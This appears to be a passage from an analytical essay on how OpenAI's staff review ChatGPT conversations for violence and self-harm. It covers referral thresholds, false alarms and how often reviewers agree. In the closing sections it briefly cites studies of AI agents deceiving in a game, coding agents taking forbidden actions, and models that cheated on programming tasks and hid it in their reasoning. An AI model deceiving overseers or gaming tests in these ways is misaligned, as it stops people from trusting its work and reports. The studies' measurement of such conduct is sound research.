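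A legal minimum for reporting would stop a company from putting its own convenience ahead of public safety, but it could work badly if companies differ in how well they recognise danger. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found slightly worse outcomes when radiologists of unequal skill had to use the same threshold. A company with poor detection might likewise report many harmless users to satisfy the rule.

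A false alarm can also do much more harm than an awkward visit. OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as support. One is about a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son. According to Rijo, the farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Depending on what he intended, the report either protected a child or helped to jail an innocent man. The dates imply that police arrested him around 20 June, so he cannot be among the people OpenAI reported in the third quarter.

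### What the number of referrals leaves out

Suppose 100 users a year would commit serious violence. The table uses invented figures to compare the old criteria with two possible results of the new ones.

| | Old criteria | New criteria, if reviewers discriminate well | New criteria, if reviewers discriminate poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 20 | 800 | 800 |
| Dangerous users reported (of 100) | 10 | 60 | 15 |
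| Dangerous users missed | 90 | 40 | 85 |
| False alarms | 10 | 740 | 785 |
| Yield | 50% | 7.5% | 2% |

If reviewers are good at telling dangerous users from harmless ones, OpenAI raises about 15 extra false alarms for each extra dangerous user it reports. If they are bad at it, the number is 155, which is too many even for someone who would accept 100. OpenAI would announce 800 referrals in both cases.

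The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. Rijo points out that the company has promised examples and "relevant data" but has not listed the figures it will include. The criteria changed before July 2026, so readers will also need figures for 2025 and early 2026 to see the effect. To tell whether the increase began with the software or with the reviewers, they will need the date of each change and the number of users, flags, human reviews and escalations in every quarter.

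Estimating yield requires information from the police. Later attacks are a poor measure, because a report that prevents an attack looks like a false alarm. It would be better to count how often officers found independent evidence of danger, such as a weapon or a written plan, and how often they concluded there was no threat. Many agencies will not share this information, so any estimate should include the number of unknown outcomes.

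Missed cases are harder to identify. OpenAI could follow a random sample of users whom reviewers investigated but did not report, but this would intrude on the privacy of people it had cleared. Comparing the names of people convicted of serious attacks with its account records would be less intrusive. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account in roughly this way, and the check would also cover users whom the software never flagged.

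OpenAI has published similar figures for another problem, detecting child sexual abuse images. In *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, Kumari reports that the company said a new detector could cut the number of images people had to review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones. Flagged images were therefore about twice as likely to be abusive. This is a real gain, but the figures don't show how many abusive images both detectors missed.

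### Alerts about self-harm

OpenAI also relies on human reviewers when a user may be suicidal. In May 2026 it introduced a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative whom the company can alert. When the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may contact this person. A trained team then reviews the case before any alert goes out, and the company aims to finish the review within an hour, according to FutureFive's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026). The alert encourages the contact to check in and includes no details of the conversation.

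The threshold for these alerts should be lower than for police reports, because a false alarm usually means an unexpected message from someone the user chose, while a delay could be fatal. The short deadline may leave reviewers less able to tell real emergencies from dark jokes or fiction. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

Milder alerts of this kind also give reviewers of violent conversations an alternative to calling the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it closes the teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Like the "inconclusive" verdict for fingerprints, this lets a company act on a doubt without treating it as a confirmed danger. Alerting the parents would be a poor choice if they are themselves in danger.

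### How often reviewers of AI conversations agree

Even with fixed criteria, the result may depend on who reviews the case. The closest evidence comes from studies of other serious problems in AI conversations. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate chatbots' responses to invented messages about mental health. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians judge how safely chatbots treated simulated users, some of them suicidal. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), annotators hired online looked for manipulation in conversations between AI agents. For *Four Bridges* (2026), three people used detailed rules to decide whether an agent had been deceptive in a game.

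The table gives each study's agreement, corrected for chance, as either kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. The two can be read the same way.

| Study | Reviewers per case | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 responses | 0.15 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | 2 online annotators | 53 conversations | 0.27 |
| *Four Bridges* | 3 annotators | 24 games | 0.71 |
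| Bentley and colleagues | 3 clinicians | 90 conversations | 0.77 |

Although the psychiatrists had trained together for 90 minutes, real differences between the responses explained only about 27% of the variation in their ratings, the same share as for doctors judging whether deaths were preventable. Much of the rest arose because some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others. On how clearly a chatbot stated its limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses two points out of five, because hardly any reminded the user that they came from an AI. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention deficit disorder, but only by 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

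Averaging the ratings of k reviewers raises reliability from r to kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. With r at 0.27, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of about 0.53, and it would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which researchers usually call excellent. Jafari and colleagues object that the average of several clinical philosophies is a standard that no psychiatrist holds. Their objection is fair if the average is treated as the truth, but a company still has to choose a standard, and it could do so openly instead of leaving the choice to whichever reviewer gets the case.

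Bentley and colleagues' clinicians probably agreed more because they filled in a form with 30 defined items, got feedback after every 30 conversations and all worked for the same company, Spring Health. The conversations also ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk, which makes agreement easier than when all the cases are alike. Even so, the most common disagreement was one clinician choosing the best rating and the other the worst.

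The same clinicians estimated how suicidal each simulated user was. Their estimates matched the level the researchers intended in 72% of ratings, were too low in about 25%, and were too high in about 3%. If the intended levels are correct, the clinicians underestimated risk much more often than they overestimated it. But an AI model played the users, and it may not have conveyed the intended level of risk.

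Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. If OpenAI had given its staff a precise form in June 2025 that required a stated target and date, they might all have agreed not to report the Tumbler Ridge user. Clear rules are most useful when reviewers see the same facts but differ over what counts. In *Four Bridges*, most of the disagreement came from two such questions, including whether an act of deception still counted if the agent later became more open.

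Rare failures also make agreement hard to measure. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with people who checked coding agents for forbidden actions. For the rarest violations, kappa fell to about zero or slightly below, even though the judges and the people agreed in most cases. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 1,000 sessions, with no overlap. They agree on 98% of sessions because both clear nearly everything, but kappa is −0.01. If five of their flags matched, they would agree on 99% and kappa would be 0.49. A company that reported only the percentage would make these two pairs look almost identical.

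Two reviewers can also agree on most cases while using different thresholds. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examined whether AI models that had cheated on programming tasks were deceptive about it in their written reasoning. A person called 24% of a random sample deceptive, while GPT-5.5 called 35% of the full set deceptive. They agreed on 87% of the 150 cases in the sample, with a kappa of 0.70. Those figures imply that in about 18 of the 19 disagreements, GPT-5.5 called the reasoning deceptive and the person did not, so the two mostly ranked the cases alike but GPT-5.5 needed less evidence.

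OpenAI could look for the same pattern among the people who decide on police referrals. The dozen employees discussed the account together in June 2025, so nobody can tell how much they would have agreed on their own. If two reviewers each wrote down the chance of an attack before discussing the case, the company could see whether they disagreed about the danger or only about how much danger justifies calling the police.
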